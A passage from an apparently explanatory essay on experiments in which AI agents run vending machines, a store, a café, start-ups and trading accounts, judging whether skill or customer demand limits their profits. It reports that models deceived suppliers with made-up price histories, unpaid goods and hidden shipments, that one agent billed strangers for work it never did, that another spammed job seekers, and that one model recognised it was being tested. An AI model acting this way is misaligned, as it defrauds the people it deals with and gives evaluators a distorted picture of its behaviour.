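| Strong human strategy (estimate) | – | About $63,000 |

A newer model doesn't always score higher. Claude Opus 5.5 earned less than Opus 5, and in November the still newer Claude Fable 5.2 came only 12th. A Chinese report, 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026), explains that Fable recognised the test and remembered details from the paper about it. Fable treated a supplier's bankruptcy as a trap and customers' complaints as exam questions. It also placed only small orders, so it missed the wholesale discounts. Its score therefore probably understates how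 well it would run a real vending machine.

GPT-6 Astra's result is the best documented profit by an AI agent, though the money was simulated. It multiplied $500 by 31 in twelve months. If the balance had grown at a steady rate, the monthly return would have been

31^(1/12) − 1 = 33%

and the doubling time would have been

12 × ln 2 / ln 31 = 2.4 months

That is almost as fast as Anthropic's revenue grew in its best quarter. At the same rate, $500 would grow to 1% of world output in a little over six years.

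The balance could not keep growing like this, because a vending machine holds a limited amount of stock and serves a limited number of people. Once the agent can afford to fill the machine, extra cash earns nothing. Suppose the year's profit of $15,015 came in evenly, at about $1,250 a month. That would be 250% of the starting balance in the first month but 9% of the balance in the twelfth, and the next doubling would take another year. Medallion's trading profits levelled off for much the same reason. To earn 1% of world output a year at Astra's level of skill, an owner would need about 84 million machines, each with its own location and customers.

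Competition lowered profit further in another version of the test, where GPT-6 Sol, Grok 4.7 and Claude Opus 5.5 ran rival machines at the same location. The three models combined finished with 22% less money than one model had, on average, when it ran a machine alone.

Some of the simulated profit also came from cheating. Andon Labs found that all three models deceived their suppliers. Opus 5.5 made up price histories, GPT-6 Sol kept goods it hadn't paid for, and Grok hid duplicate shipments. A real supplier would eventually stop delivering or sue. The simulated suppliers may also be too trusting, since they are language models and can reward an agent for promises no real company would believe.

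The Decoder's *Only three AI models finished above starting capital* describes a test designed to avoid that weakness, in which fixed rules decide what happens to a simulated start-up over 500 days. Many of the 14 models went bankrupt, and only three ended even their best run with more than the $1 million they started with. Claude Fable 5 reached $47.15 million in its best run, doubling its money every three months, though a model's best run is partly luck.

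### A store and a café

In 2026 Andon Labs moved on to larger businesses with ordinary customers. It rented a shop in San Francisco and a café in Stockholm and gave each to an AI agent to run. The work required people, so both agents advertised jobs, held phone interviews and hired staff.

Claude ran the San Francisco store. Between early March and late June, the store's bank balance fell from about $100,000 to $66,612, partly because of rent, according to *Vending-Bench* (Petersson, 2026), a talk by one of Andon Labs' founders. The store made 512 sales, fewer than five a day, for $17,194. Running the AI cost $15,744, or 92 cents for every dollar of sales. No shop could afford that, because it also has to pay for its stock. The store had apparently not recovered by September, when a reporter found no customers there (Slashdot, *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store*, 2026).

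Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro ran the café at first, with a budget of $21,000. Landymore (2026) reports in *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop* that it arranged the electricity, the suppliers and a permit for outdoor seating. It then ordered 3,000 rubber gloves, 6,000 napkins and canned tomatoes that no dish on the menu used, and on some days it failed to order bread. It also told a customer who claimed to have a 99% discount how to redeem it. In about two months it paid suppliers $15,000 and took in $9,000.

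Many of these mistakes came from poor memory. An agent can consider only a limited amount of text at once, so it may repeat an order once the record of the first one drops out of view. The San Francisco store had a similar problem in August, when its agent dismissed a worker who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts, but only after someone reminded it of the attendance policy it had written, according to *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026).

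Andon Labs replaced Gemini with GPT-5.5, and the café's results improved slightly. The comparison is unfair because Gemini had managed the opening, when newspaper articles brought in curious visitors. GPT-5.5 was harder to trick but made errors of its own. For example, when asked to justify the opening hours, it replied that the café had never sold anything outside them, even though the café had been closed at those times. In November, customers still made fewer than ten purchases on most days, and on many days running the AI cost at least as much as the café's revenue (Tuutti (2026), in *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can’t turn a profit*).

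### Agents that chose their own business

A café may be a bad business for an AI, but two other experiments let the agents choose their own. In Bottleneck Labs' *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026), seven models each received $300, a computer and an instruction to make as much money as possible. After 72 hours they had earned nothing. One invoiced strangers more than $12,000 for work it hadn't done, and the experimenters cancelled the invoices. Another collected about 780 job seekers' email addresses and sent them spam, and a third was idle for over 40 hours.

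Computing for the seven agents cost about $2,800, or $400 each. An AI with no backer that started with $300 would therefore have run out of money for computing in less than three days.

In the most recent trial, on 30 November 2026, Andon Labs had some of the strongest models available, Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Neon, start five businesses each. Every business had $1,000, a bank account, a debit card and a website, and the rules banned unsolicited messages and human help. Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench* lists results from a loss of $18 to a loss of $503. *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* (Faisal, 2026) adds that the 15 businesses made 12 sales totalling $825.91 and together lost $2,742 before the cost of computing.

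GPT-6.2 Astra came first with an average loss of $89, mainly because it made almost no effort to sell. It spent little on advertising, turned paying customers away and sold nothing. Claude made 11 of the 12 sales, mostly of energy reports for builders and printed programmes for funerals, but lost an average of $203 per business.

Claude's businesses were closer to breaking even than this suggests. They took in about $698 and spent about $1,711. Of the people who clicked on their advertisements, 1.7% bought something, compared with about 4% for a typical business run by people. At a 4% rate and with the same spending, they would have taken in about $1,640 and lost about $70 in total, again before computing costs. The trial also lasted only 77 hours. Few human founders make a profit that quickly, and the trial included none for comparison.

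| Trial | Money provided | Period | Sales | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| San Francisco store | About $100,000 | March–June 2026 | $17,194 | Balance down about $33,000, partly from rent |
| Stockholm café under Gemini | $21,000 | About two months from April 2026 | About $9,000 | About $6,000 lost before fixed costs |
| Bottleneck Labs' seven agents | $300 each | 72 hours | None | Nearly $3,200 spent, mostly on computing |
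| Andon Labs' 15 start-ups | $1,000 each | 77 hours | $826 | $2,742 lost before computing costs |

### Trading contests

Trading looks like a better test of pure ability because a trader doesn't have to persuade anyone to buy. From mid-October to early November 2025, the start-up Nof1 ran the best-known contest, Alpha Arena, in which six models each got $10,000 to trade cryptocurrency contracts without human help. Alibaba's Qwen3 Max gained about 22% and DeepSeek's model about 5%. The other four lost roughly 30% to 63%, partly because they borrowed heavily and paid a lot in fees.

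A gain of 22% in 17 days would, if sustained, double money in two months, but it is weak evidence of skill. Suppose each account typically moved 5% a day, which is plausible for cryptocurrency bets made with borrowed money. Over 17 days, chance alone would give returns a standard deviation of about 21%. The best of six traders with no skill would on average finish about 1.27 standard deviations above the average, a gain of 26% before fees.

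These contests are much too short to distinguish skill from luck. After T years, a trader's average return is about S√T standard errors above zero, where S is the Sharpe ratio. Even an excellent trader with a ratio of 2 needs a year to reach two standard errors, the usual threshold for ruling out luck. The models in the 2025 contests are also several generations old, so their losses are weak evidence about current ones.

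### Gifts, and companies with hardly any staff

The AI agent best known for its wealth did little to earn it. Truth Terminal, a chatbot that posts on social media, received $50,000 in bitcoin from the investor Marc Andreessen in July 2024. That October, a stranger created a digital token based on the bot's jokes and sent the bot some. The bot promoted the token, whose total value passed $1 billion within weeks, and its holdings made it a millionaire on paper. Nearly all of this wealth came from a gift, publicity and a booming market. The token has since lost most of its value. The bot's creator controlled its wallet, so the bot never legally owned any money.

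Some people have used AI to build large businesses with almost no employees. Medvi, an American company that sells weight-loss drugs online, started in September 2024 with about $20,000 and had sales of about $401 million in 2025. Its founder used AI to write software, make advertisements and answer customers, and hired only his brother. In June 2025, the software company Wix paid about $80 million for Base44, a tool for building apps, when Base44 was about six months old and had one founder and a handful of staff.

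These cases are evidence that AI can relieve a shortage of staff and managers, but much weaker evidence that an AI could have earned the money alone. Medvi's founder chose a product for which demand was already soaring, and other companies supplied the doctors, pharmacies and delivery. Much of Medvi's $401 million went straight to those companies, whose employees don't appear in Medvi's headcount.

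### How long skill will be the limit

Agents have improved quickly. They failed at running real vending machines in early 2025, but within about a year the task had become too easy to be interesting. The top score in the simulation nearly doubled between early 2026 and September. Two more doublings at that pace would bring it to the estimated human level in a little over a year. Petersson's chart shows slower progress, with the best Western models adding about $800 a month to their scores. At that rate, they would reach the human level in about five years. Either way, the kinds of mistakes that ruined the first shop look temporary, and better memory alone would prevent many of the later ones.

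However, a perfectly run café with ten customers a day would still lose money. More skill can improve advertisements and reduce waste, but it doesn't make many more people walk past the door. Claude's five start-ups would have roughly broken even with a human rate of sales. After that, like any other small business, they would have needed to find more buyers at a cost below what those buyers bring in. On this reading, the number of customers becomes the binding limit almost as soon as skill stops being one. Competitors would also follow closely, since Chinese models trail Western ones by only about 131 days in the vending simulation.

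The second reading fits shops and cafés better than it fits AI in general. Anthropic took in almost $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, largely by selling the work of the same family of models that couldn't run a small store at a profit. The difference is that Anthropic's customers bring their own tasks, check the results and trust the company. An agent with its own account has to find such customers and win their trust itself. A far more capable system might do so easily, or might choose a business that no current agent would think of. Trials with today's models can't rule out either possibility.

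These agents have also had little practice at reinvesting, which compounding requires. One of Andon Labs' AI-run radio stations accepted $250 for an advertising slot, but tended to spend its money as soon as it came in, often on new songs. Claudius expanded to two more cities, but only because Anthropic's staff there had asked for machines.
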